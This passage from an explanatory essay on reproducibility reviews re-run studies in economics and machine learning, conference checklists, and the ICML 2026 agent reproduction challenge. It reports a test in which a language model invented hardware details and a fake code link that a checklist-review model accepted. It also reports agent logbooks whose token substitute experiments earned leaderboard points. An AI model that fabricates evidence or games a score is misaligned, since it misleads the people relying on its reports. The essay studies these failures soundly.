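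Failures caused by changed software versions are harder to repair. R installs the newest version of an add-on by default, so a program from 2016 may call an add-on from 2020 that works differently. The R version from 2015 did best on packages from 2016 and 2017, and the one from June 2020, which probably none of the authors had used, generally did poorly. The average package used about six add-ons in 2015 and nine in 2020, and any of them can change. Only two packages used renv, a tool that records the exact add-on versions.

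Even a list of add-ons may not be enough to re-run a notebook. Samuel and Mietchen found nothing wrong with the lists for the 5,429 notebooks whose software would not install. They suspect the cause was further add-ons that the listed ones need, which an author who lists everything she installed herself would not know about.

Longer programs fail more often. In the ecology study, code of about 1,600 lines had an estimated 23% chance of running, compared with 13% for code of about 3,900 lines. The number of add-ons and the year made no detectable difference.

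Some failures came from the test itself, because Trisovic and colleagues could not tell what order an author meant the files to run in. Suppose one program in a package cleans the data and another runs the regression. If the machine starts with the regression, the program stops because the cleaned file doesn't exist yet. A student at the AEA's Lab would have read the README and run the cleaning program first.

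### Code that runs but gives other numbers

Of the 1,203 notebooks that ran to the end, 324 (27%) gave different results. The most likely main cause is unrecorded software versions. Only one of the 324 came with a standard file listing its add-ons, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical results. Two older versions of Python, 2.7 and 3.6, account for 85% of the notebooks with different results but only 7% of those with identical ones.

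The order of steps can also matter. A notebook lets an author run blocks of code, called cells, in any order and any number of times. Suppose one cell of the wage study drops the best-paid 1% of workers, and the author accidentally ran it twice. Her 3,000 records fell to 2,970 and then to 2,940, and she computed her coefficient from the 2,940. A checker who runs each cell once, from top to bottom, has 2,970 records and gets a different coefficient. Spreadsheets cause the same problem, because a checker can't re-run a deletion that the author made by hand.

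Notebooks often fail to reproduce their results even when the cells are run in the author's original order. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* describes an earlier study that tested GitHub notebooks this way. About 24% ran, but only about 4% gave the original results, and that study did not clearly explain why.

Many statistical methods use random numbers. An economist may estimate how uncertain a coefficient is by drawing a thousand random samples from her data and seeing how much the coefficient varies across them. The computer generates the draws from a starting number called the seed. If she does not fix the seed, the standard error might be 0.0101 in one run and 0.0098 in the next. The difference rarely matters, but it can move a p-value from 0.049 to 0.051.

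The data may have changed too. A program that downloads unemployment figures from a statistical office gets this year's revised figures, while the author's table used last year's. The two extracts of French customs records that Vilhuber compared differed in a similar way.

Hardware usually has the smallest effect. Computers round after each step of a sum, so in standard floating-point arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two processors that split a long sum differently can therefore produce results that differ in the last digits. Some methods magnify these differences, such as searches for the best-fitting value among several that fit almost equally well. Brodeur and colleagues list numerical fragility among the causes of failure that Chang and Li found.

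Neither mass study reports how often seeds, data revisions or hardware cause re-runs to fail. Samuel and Mietchen's 27% counts any change in the output, including changes in the counters that number the cells, so it is not a rate of serious discrepancies. One difference early in a notebook can also cause several more below it.

Trisovic and colleagues looked at the output of only three packages, drawn at random from the 127 whose files had all run. In one, two of the three logs had tables identical to the originals and the third differed in some decimals, perhaps because an add-on was no longer available. Another printed its two correlations but could not save its graph on the test machine. The last ran without error and printed its estimates. These cases are mildly reassuring, but three packages are too few to estimate a rate.

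### Numbers copied wrongly into the paper

The mass studies could not have caught the error in the wage study. Samuel and Mietchen compared new output with the output stored in the notebook, and for her notebook both would be 0.074. The 0.080 appears only in the article, so only someone who compared the article with the output would see the mismatch.

Such mismatches can survive peer review, even in work on this subject. Trisovic and colleagues write that "about 40%" of their packages contain code in languages other than R, but the counts they give, 669 out of 2,091, come to 32%. Their abstract gives a failure rate of 56% after automatic repair, but the results table has 2,223 errors and 1,472 successes after repair, a failure rate of 60%. The table gives 56% as the success rate for the two runs combined. The abstract may refer to a different subset of files, so the second mismatch may not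 be an error. Both mismatches were already in the 2021 preprint, and neither changes the conclusions. The team published its data and code, so anyone can check which figures are right.

### Coding errors that change a finding

Suppose the wage survey records a refusal to answer as 99, and the author's program reads this as 99 years of schooling. The coefficient will be wrong, but the program will run without an error message, and its output will match the printed table every time if she copied the numbers correctly.

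*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, a working paper from Brodeur's project, reports coding errors in about 25% of 110 studies, not counting missing add-ons and broken paths. Over 85% of the project's results were computationally reproducible. If the same share of papers was reproducible, at least one paper in ten reproduced despite an error in its code.

Not all of these errors change a finding. After the original authors responded, nobody in Brodeur's project disputed that the errors existed, but authors and checkers sometimes disagreed about how much they mattered. Checkers therefore found errors that changed the result in at most 25% of these papers. The true share could be higher, since checkers miss some errors.

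A successful re-run can be the first step towards finding an error. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper that came with a notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to reproduce the computations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction. The paper might not have been retracted if the code had been private.

### When checkers disagree

Checkers also make mistakes. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), Breznau and colleagues had 85 teams re-run the same study of immigration and attitudes to policy. They randomly gave some teams the original code and others only a description of the methods and results.

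| What the teams received | Same sign and significance | Same to the second decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Study and code | 95.7% | 76.9% |
| Description only | 89.3% | 48.1% |

Because the assignment was random, the gap between the rows is good evidence that having the code makes a reproduction more exact. More surprisingly, teams with the code (top row) still missed the second decimal almost a quarter of the time. Breznau and colleagues traced the failures to mistakes and differences in procedure. After they had dealt with the mistakes, only the group with the code reproduced the results reliably.

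If the original results are right, 4.3% of verdicts from teams with the code were false alarms, even by the looser standard. Someone who checked 20 correct results at that rate would report at least one failure 58% of the time:

1 − 0.957²⁰ = 0.58

This assumes the mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster in the less careful teams. If so, fewer reports would contain a false alarm, but some would contain several.

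SCORE had the same problem. For 21 of the 62 claims that more than one team re-ran, Miske and colleagues rated one team's result as a closer match than another's. Differences in materials may partly explain this. The analysts' own verdicts were also stricter than the project's numerical rule. They considered 62% of papers reproduced, while 72% fell at least approximately within the rule's limits, though the two percentages cover slightly different sets of papers.

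The outcome of a re-run depends partly on the time and skill of the people doing it. Brodeur and colleagues note that one person may spend a few hours checking a paper's main results while another spends several days checking the whole paper, and that their verdicts can conflict. About 17% of the teams in Brodeur's project contacted the authors for help reproducing the results, and a team that had not asked might have reported a failure. Brodeur also found that more experienced teams reported less robust results when they ran robustness checks.

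A report of failure is more useful if it states how long the checker worked, what materials she had and whether she asked the author for help. A second checker takes little extra work and can catch the first one's mistakes before anyone announces that a result does not reproduce.

### What a failure shows

Suppose 1,000 papers report one number each, and in 100 of them the number is wrong, meaning that the author's own analysis of her own data gives a different one. Suppose also that half of all replication packages crash because of problems with file paths and add-ons, whether or not the number is right. Of the 500 packages that crash, 50 have a wrong number, so learning that a package crashed leaves the chance of a wrong number at 10%.

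The other 500 packages run, and the 50 with wrong numbers produce a mismatch. Suppose 10% of the 450 correct ones do too, because of an unset seed or a changed add-on. That adds 45 mismatches, so the chance that a mismatch comes from a wrong number is

50 ÷ (50 + 45) = 53%

A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it is not enough to show that the published number is wrong. If careless authors tend both to write code that crashes and to miscopy their tables, a crash is also weak evidence of errors in the tables. We don't know how strongly the two problems are correlated, because neither mass study compared its output with the published articles at scale.

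Missing data are like a crash in this respect, although an unexplained refusal to share them is more suspicious, as it was with Surgisphere.

A common objection to these studies is that most re-runs fail because of housekeeping problems, so failure rates overstate how unreliable published results are. The counts support this objection, since three quarters of the notebooks failed over software. Samuel and Mietchen say that problems such as missing software or data are often easy to fix by hand in a single notebook. These failures don't show that 94% of the notebooks had wrong results.

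But nobody can confirm a result that can't be regenerated, and the fixes are not always easy. Samuel and Mietchen cite a closer study of 22 notebooks from five biomedical publications, whose authors reproduced only three, even after trying some repairs by hand. Wrong numbers behind a crash, like the 50 in the example, stay hidden until somebody repairs the crash.

The objection is right that failure rates are not error rates, but that doesn't justify leaving the code broken. An author can often fix a file path in minutes, while a stranger may need days to work out what was in the missing folder. A data editor who sends the package back therefore gives the job to the person who can do it with the least work. After the repair, all 1,000 packages in the example will run, and the remaining mismatches are worth investigating.

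A match is limited evidence too, because a checker who runs the author's program repeats the author's mistakes, including the 99 years of schooling. A checker who writes a new program from the article's description is less likely to match the result to the second decimal, as Breznau and colleagues found, but also less likely to repeat the same mistakes. A match is then better evidence that the author's code does what the article describes.

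### What a checklist can prevent

Most of the housekeeping failures have known remedies that can go on a checklist. Trisovic and colleagues advise authors to use paths that work on any computer, record the version of each add-on and provide a script that runs the files in order. Authors can also fix their random seeds and keep a dated copy of any data they download. Vilhuber advises having the program save the tables, which would have prevented the 0.080 error.

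A checklist covers only what the author knows. She can honestly tick "all add-ons listed" without knowing that one add-on needs another, or she may mistakenly believe that she ran each cell once. Running the code on a different computer reveals these problems and shows whether the numbers depend on the software version. Authors can do much of this themselves, and Trisovic and colleagues recommend testing the code in a clean environment before publishing it. To find a copying error in the manuscript, somebody also has to compare the output with the printed table.

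Neither a checklist nor a run would reveal that the program counts refusals as 99 years of schooling. Someone has to read the code alongside the questionnaire or test the program on data with a known answer. For example, the author could make up data for ten workers, one of whom refuses to answer, and check whether the program leaves that one out. R has add-ons for writing such tests, but Trisovic and colleagues did not find them in any of the replication packages they studied.

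## What have checklists and reproducibility challenges done for machine learning?

Machine learning conferences have mostly used two cheaper substitutes for a data editor. They ask authors to fill in a checklist about their own paper, and they invite volunteers to re-run papers after acceptance. One reason is the number of papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 12,026 at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. The AEA's Lab, by comparison, handles about 400 articles a year.

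### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

One of the five, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), started a programme in 2019 with a code policy, a compulsory checklist and a volunteer challenge. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) is candid about how the programme went, but it was written by the people who introduced it.

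Under the code policy, NeurIPS expected accepted papers that tested a new algorithm to come with code, but did not require it. The code was not due until the final version, so reviewers often judged a paper without it. Some researchers objected that their data were confidential or that their employer owned the software. Others said that few people could afford to repeat the largest experiments, or that anyone who runs an author's code repeats the author's mistakes. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with confidential data add results on a public dataset. They agree that code can contain mistakes, but say that having it makes a result much easier to check.

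| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and reviewers take it into account | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share at NeurIPS rose by at least 24 percentage points in a year. But ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, reached 67% that year through encouragement alone, before it had a checklist. The NeurIPS checklist therefore probably explains little of the rise.

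Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. For each item they answered yes, no or not applicable. Nearly all (97%) said they had clearly described their algorithm or model. More surprisingly, 36% said error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so more than a quarter of all submissions were other kinds of paper whose authors gave this answer.

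Pineau and colleagues could compare one checklist answer with what reviewers had seen. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. No reviewer confirmed it for the rest, roughly 770 of the 6,743 submissions. Some of those answers may still be true, since reviewers may have overlooked a link. Whether a paper comes with code is about the easiest item on the list to check, and the accuracy of the other answers is unknown.

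Reviewers made limited use of the code and checklist answers. They looked at the code in 43% of the cases where they reported that a paper came with it, and 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but this may be because careful authors tend both to write better papers and to tick more boxes. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

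### Who reads the answers today

The current checklist dates from 2021, when NeurIPS (2021) combined parts of the earlier one, some of them word for word, with questions about ethics and social impact. In its 2026 paper template, NeurIPS tells authors to answer each question with yes, no or N/A and to justify the answer in a sentence or two. The first question is whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper shows, and a later one is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results.

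The checklist answers go to the reviewers, the area chairs who supervise them, and the ethics reviewers, and NeurIPS later publishes the answers with the paper. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without sending them to review, but authors can usually answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, such as that error bars would have taken too much computing. They do not have to release code unless it is central to the contribution. If a paper concerns a model that only its owner can run, other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

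According to the NeurIPS template, reviewers will be asked to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In its *Main Track Handbook*, however, NeurIPS only invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool and tells them that they need not read the supplementary material, so an author can answer "yes" and point to an appendix that no reviewer opens.

The handbook gives NeurIPS the right to investigate possible breaches of its code of ethics at any time, even after publication. NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's published status and inform the authors' employers. A deliberately false checklist answer would probably count as a breach, because the code asks authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. But nobody is assigned to check for false answers, so someone would have to notice one before NeurIPS could investigate.

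Conferences may not see verification as the main purpose of their checklists. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language processing conferences, says its checklist covers information reviewers often ask for, so authors can answer common questions in advance. A truthful "no" helps with this, and punishing it would be a mistake.

Checking the answers by hand would take reviewers a lot of time, so NeurIPS (2024) tested whether a language model could help. Authors could submit a draft and get comments on their checklist before the deadline. Over 70% of the 78 who answered the follow-up survey found the model useful, and 35 listed specific changes they planned to make. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate.

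The organisers then tried to fool the assistant. They had a second language model rewrite the authors' justifications without changing the papers, and the scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a hardware description for one paper and a web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant accepted both. A program that reads only what an author writes can't verify it. Opening the link would have shown that the code was missing, and where code does exist, running it would test much more.

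### Did checklists make authors share more?

Coakley and colleagues studied 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They had a language model read each paper and record seven items, including whether it linked to code, used public data and named the hardware. They tested the method against hand-labeled papers. About 92% of the papers were empirical, and the percentages below refer only to these.

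| Empirical papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Public data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

Nobody opened the code links for this study, so a link to an empty page would have counted. The data row is also easier to satisfy than an economics journal's rule, because a paper qualifies if it uses a well-known public dataset. Most papers already used one in 2014, so nearly all of the change comes from code.

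To test whether checklists contributed, Coakley and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after each conference introduced its checklist. The table gives the slopes for two items, in percentage points per year.

| Conference | Checklist from | Code links, before and after | Hardware, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0, then 4.9 | 0.8, then 11.7 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5, then 4.4 | 1.1, then 1.9 |
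| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8, then 5.2 | −0.3, then 1.2 |
| ICLR (optional statement) | 2022 | 4.9, then 0.0 | 1.6, then 2.2 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7, then 1.4 | 1.6, then 7.4 |

Code sharing was already growing by about five points a year at every conference before the conference introduced a checklist, and afterwards it grew faster only at IJCAI. Across all seven items and five conferences, 15 of the 35 trends became steeper. If each trend were equally likely to become steeper or flatter, 15 or more would become steeper 84% of the time. About 23 would have had to become steeper to suggest a general effect.

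The result is good evidence that checklists did not start the rise, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, because the test compares only slopes. If a checklist lifted code sharing from 45% to 70% in its first year, and the share then grew by five points a year as before, the slopes would match and the test would miss the 25-point jump. The rise at NeurIPS from under 50% to 74.4% may have been such a jump, although ICML's 67% suggests that something other than a checklist caused most of it. Growth also tends to slow as a share approaches 100%, which could hide a benefit.

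The date ICML introduced its checklist is also uncertain. Coakley and colleagues date it to 2023, but Pineau and colleagues write that ICML had already adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020. If so, the "before" period for ICML includes three years in which authors may have filled in a checklist.

NeurIPS has the longest record after introducing a checklist, and five of its seven trends became steeper, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences. This could easily be chance, which would produce five or more out of seven 23% of the time. Hardware was the only item whose reporting sped up at all five conferences. An author can report hardware by adding a sentence, whereas releasing code may take days of cleaning up and an employer's permission. Checklists may therefore work best on the items that are easiest for authors to meet.

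*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), a study of articles about models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, found a larger difference. In 2025, 30 of the 101 articles that cited the newest reporting guideline for such models shared their code, compared with 42 of the 356 that cited the older version. Because these articles are all from the same year, the general trend over time doesn't explain the difference, but authors who look up the newest guideline may be more willing to share anyway.

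Company researchers do not appear to have held back the rise in documentation in machine learning. Since 2018, papers with at least one industry author have documented more items than purely academic papers in most comparisons. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, good documentation in those papers would be weak evidence of how companies document their most valuable models.

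### What happened when people repeated the work

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) draws on Raff's records of trying to implement algorithms from 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He worked from the text of each paper and excluded any whose code he had seen before he succeeded. A paper passed if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) did.

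Raff tried to reproduce papers without looking at their code, which is a harder test than running it. Papers passed more often if they were easy to read and gave their hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training a model. Naming the hardware made no detectable difference. Neither did releasing code, which is unsurprising since Raff didn't use it.

Help from authors seems to have mattered a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced 139 of the other 205, or 68%, without writing to their authors, so he probably wrote mainly when he was stuck. Authors with sound results may be more willing to reply, which would exaggerate the benefit of asking.

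Raff did all the work himself, and one paper took him four and a half years on and off. Many of the papers described popular methods that other people had already implemented, which probably raised his success rate. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, using the original code where they could find it. They dropped eight of their 30 papers because they could not get the necessary data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the original authors. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%), and five of the 15 with data only (33%). If code made no difference, a gap this large in either direction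 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

They set a low standard for partial success, requiring only one matching experiment. One of the six successes with code is a paper for which they completed only one of ten experiments. They completed every experiment for just three of the 22 papers and ran out of time on 12. Their summary counts six papers as full successes, but their list of individual papers labels only one that way, which is the kind of mismatch a data editor looks for. The combined figures for full and partial success are therefore safer to use.

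Gundersen and colleagues found that problems with data mattered more than untidy code. In five studies, the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and all five reproduction attempts failed or ended without a result. Four other studies did not specify their random seeds, but the team still reproduced at least part of each. They also found no sign that describing the computing infrastructure helped. These patterns are tentative because they come from only 22 papers, but Raff found the same for hardware in a larger sample. Computing infrastructure, the one item whose reporting sped up everywhere after checklists, may therefore be among the least useful for reproduction.

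Other tests with shared code have gone worse. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study by Arvan and others that used open code and data to try to repeat eight language-processing papers and succeeded with two. They also cite a 2021 review by Belz and others, which found that when language-processing experiments were repeated under the same conditions, the results were worse than the original more often than they were better. Chance alone should produce better and worse results about equally often, so researchers may have been publishing their luckier runs.

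In the ReproNLP shared tasks, which ran again in 2025, teams take a published study in which people rated a language system's output and recruit new people to rate the output again. This is a replication because the ratings are new, so a lower average may mean only that the new raters are stricter.

### A field-wide rate that nobody tested

Coakley and colleagues used Gundersen's two success rates to estimate how much of the whole field would reproduce. In 2024, 64% of empirical papers had code and public data, and another 27% had public data only. Their estimate is

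0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% = 64%

The same calculation for 2014, with 11% and 57%, gives 28%. The paper states that these rates were inferred from documentation and not tested. The 2024 estimate equals the share of papers with code and data only by coincidence.

The estimate depends on very few papers. Six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 97%, and five out of 15 are compatible with one from 15% to 58%. The 2024 figure would be 35% if both rates were at the low end and 78% if both were at the high end. Replacing the 86% rate from the seven papers with the 25% from the study of eight language-processing papers would lower the 2024 figure to about 25%.

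The calculation also assumes that a paper with code is as likely to reproduce in 2024 as in 2014. If the few researchers who shared code in 2014 were more careful than those who started sharing later, the reproduction rate rose by less than estimated. The growth in sharing is well established, but nobody has measured how much it improved reproduction.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

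Volunteers have re-run many more papers than these studies did. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* traces the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) to 2018, when Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR. In the early rounds, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Many were students, because professors used the challenge as a final course project, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around it.

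The round at NeurIPS 2019 began on October 31, just after the deadline for final versions, so participants could use any code the authors had released. They could also write to the authors. Participants from 73 institutions claimed 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and the conference's reviewers assessed 84 reports. The 2019 ICLR round had produced 26 reports.

In their reports, participants state which claims they tested, what they did and how closely their results matched the original ones. Many reports link to new code. The organisers put all the submitted reports online, and the journal *ReScience* published a small number that reviewers selected.

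Pineau and colleagues decided against giving each paper a reproducibility score because they found that most reports did not lend themselves to one. The current organisers also reject a simple verdict of "reproducible" or "not". This is fair to a paper with six claims of which four hold up, but after eight years the challenge has no overall success rate. The organisers could still calculate one from the reports if they recorded a result for each claim, as Miske and colleagues did, though it would describe only the papers that volunteers had picked.

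The organisers worried that researchers had little reason to reproduce papers, since a reproduction doesn't introduce a new method or beat a record. To make the work more prestigious, in 2023 they moved publication from *ReScience* to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a well-regarded journal, and in 2025 they held a separate conference at Princeton. For 2026 the challenge is an official NeurIPS track.

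NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites researchers to study any paper or group of papers that a top machine learning conference or journal has published since 2025. TMLR must first accept the study after full peer review, and the challenge's committee then checks mainly whether it suits the track. The track welcomes both confirmations and failures, and it includes automated re-runs. A separate challenge at ICML 2026 left such re-runs to AI agents. The NeurIPS organisers strongly recommend that participants share their own code but do not require it. The round has no results yet. The organisers planned to notify authors on October 7, 2026, and the accepted studies will appear at the conference in Sydney from December 6 to 13.

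The new format should produce better studies because experienced reviewers will examine each one, but it is less suited to checking large numbers of papers. The organisers say the best submissions went beyond the original claims, for example by testing them in new settings. Someone who spends two days running a paper's code and gets the same table has done what a data editor wants, but will probably struggle to publish that result as a journal article.

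### A checklist compared with a data editor's run

Suppose the wage study had been submitted to a machine learning conference. Its author could honestly say that she had supplied her data and code, described her regression and reported a standard error. Her table would still show 0.080, and her program would still produce 0.074. A volunteer might find the error if one happened to choose her paper, but the student at the AEA's Lab would find it routinely.

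| | Checklist | Volunteer challenge | Data editor's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the paper | Its author | Anyone who picks it | The journal's staff |
| Papers covered | Every submission | A small share | Every accepted paper whose code the staff can run |
| When | At submission and in the final version | After publication | Before publication |
| Usual result of a problem | A justification | A public report | A correction |

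Checklists do have the advantage of covering information that leaves no trace in the files, such as how many settings an author tried before choosing the one in the paper. It makes sense to use them for facts that only the author knows and to test everything else directly.

A conference could not easily copy the AEA's full procedure. At the AEA's 2025 cost of about $930 per article, checking all 12,026 papers from 2024 would cost about $11 million a year, excluding computing. Computing could add a lot to that, because training a model can take far more of it than running a regression. Checking a random 5% of papers would cost about $560,000, also excluding computing. If the conference announced the check in advance and drew the sample after authors had submitted their final versions, every author would still have a reason to make sure that the code runs.

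## How well do AI agents re-run published work?

Every scheme described so far, from the AEA's Lab to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, can check only as much as people have time for. AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files on their own) might do some of this work. Xu and Yang's automated workflow covered 384 papers, and a public challenge in the summer of 2026 covered nearly six times as many.

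### The ICML 2026 open reproduction challenge

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the challenge with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. From July 15 to August 2, anyone could choose a paper accepted at ICML 2026, have a coding agent try to reproduce its claims, and publish a logbook of the attempt. Writing for the organisers in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid counts 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The AEA's Lab would need more than five years to handle that many papers.

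| Result | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Different teams got conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

A paper can appear in more than one row. Many of the remaining attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or the agent had run only a small test.

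Some of the discrepancies were real mistakes in the papers. Abid mentions a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss function (the quantity that training minimises) from the one in its theory. In another case, padding, the filler that makes inputs equally long, had distorted an evaluation. Authors contacted by the organisers confirmed several findings and began corrections. But later review showed that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong.

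The work was also cheap. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, or $15,000 in total. That is about $2.20 per logbook, although participants may also have spent their own money. A budget this small is much better suited to checking a theorem or a small experiment than to training a large model.

### What "verified" meant

The challenge accepted much looser tests than the AEA's Lab does. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participants' agents, required an agent that found no code or data to attempt its own version of the experiment. The agent could replace the paper's language model with a similar one if that model was not the paper's contribution. In the guide's sample entry, a claim counts as reproduced when the agent measures 0.841 and the paper reports 0.843. The Lab would normally report this difference as a discrepancy.

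Many of these attempts were therefore robustness checks or replications in the sense used here. Readers can learn more from them than from a re-run of the same code, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because the model, the code and the random draws may all have changed.

An automated judge then read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim, and the leaderboard ranked participants by points. The most detailed account of the scoring comes from a commenter who rebuilt the standings from public files and posted under a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant. A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a "toy" result (one from a much reduced experiment) earned one, and an inconclusive result earned none. A single language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook.

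Rewarding "verified" and "falsified" equally was sensible, because it gave participants no reason to prefer agreeing with a paper. But both verdicts earned twice as much as admitting that the test was too small, and the ranking also rewarded volume. The top two participants published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days, about 19 a day each, so they can't have read many of those papers closely.

The commenter also found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These figures are unofficial, but the number of papers is close to Abid's 242. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, 142 were verified in somebody else's logbook.

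One of the 142 is a mathematical statement that covers values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 in 60 variants and found that the statement failed. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 in three variants and found that it held. The statement also failed at 0.66 in that agent's test, but this was attributed in the logbook to slow convergence. The judge marked the first logbook "falsified" and the second "verified". As the commenter put it, the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper", and each verdict here fits the evidence in its logbook.

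A mathematician would see immediately that the first test answers the question and the second does not. The judge missed this because it was not comparing the two logbooks. Similarly, the NeurIPS checklist assistant accepted a justification that cited a nonexistent web address. A logbook is better evidence than a justification because it records the commands and their output, but someone still has to check whether the agent ran the right test.

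Sometimes the test had almost nothing to do with the paper. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper about PipeSD, a system that divides a language model's work between the cloud and a local device. One of its claims is that PipeSD cuts the cloud's energy use by 14% to 25%. For the logbook, a small Claude model answered ten maths problems, and JIghomena compared the length of its right and wrong answers. The test did not run PipeSD or measure energy use. JIghomena used five maths problems in the same way for a paper on detecting deception in language models.

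JIghomena labelled four of the PipeSD claims "toy" and the other two inconclusive, so by those labels the logbook adds nothing to the verified count. It is still one of the 6,816 logbooks, and JIghomena expected it to earn four points. The guide allowed a substitute experiment only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible. According to a collection on Hugging Face, a participant testing a paper on matching photographs to places wrote that an 18% figure "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The claim might be flawed, or the effect might appear only at full scale.

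The headline figure of 51% also needs care because a paper counted if just one of its claims was verified. The top two participants' logbooks had between five and six claims each on average. If every paper had five claims, the figures in the table would mean that agents verified between 20% of claims (if each partly verified paper had one verified claim) and 43% (if each had four). Papers also had three logbooks on average, so many claims had more than one chance to be verified.

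According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), members of the organisers' team read the logbooks before confirming the winners, rather than relying on the judge alone. If they also graded a few hundred of the other logbooks, chosen at random, by hand, they could estimate how often the judge was right.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

The challenge had no control group, so it can't show whether people with agents do better than people without them. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its replication package. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and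 run up to two robustness checks.

Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. In AI-led teams, ChatGPT was meant to do the reasoning, so members could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves. They uploaded the files, asked ChatGPT what to do, and ran code on their own computers only if ChatGPT had supplied it and could not run the analysis itself. The organisers relied on the teams' honesty to enforce this.

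| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The organisers had already reproduced all the selected results with only small changes, such as new file paths. Every failure in the table was therefore due to the team rather than the paper, and the AI-led teams would have wrongly reported that almost two thirds of the papers could not be reproduced.

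ChatGPT gave the AI-assisted teams no measurable advantage in reproducing results. In focus groups the following April, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams took slightly longer on average than the human-only teams. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. After adjusting for differences between teams, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in reproduction rates runs from 14 percentage points worse with ChatGPT to 11 points better.

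The results on error detection are more worrying. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. A major error was one that could in theory affect the claims, such as a mistake in the variable under study. The AI-assisted teams may have trusted ChatGPT too much, or spent time on prompts instead of reading the code. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that skilled researchers may have tried harder when working without AI. Much of the human-only advantage came from teams that used Stata, a commercial statistics program.

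Human-only teams did better than teams that used AI, but they still did poorly at this task. At each event, two of the papers contained errors the organisers already knew about, and the average team missed 85% of those errors.

The experiment also covered transcription errors, like the one in the invented wage study. Human-only teams found on average 0.65 more of these than AI-led teams. The gap is surprising because the task needs no economics, but AI-led teams had to get the code to run before they could compare its output with the table.

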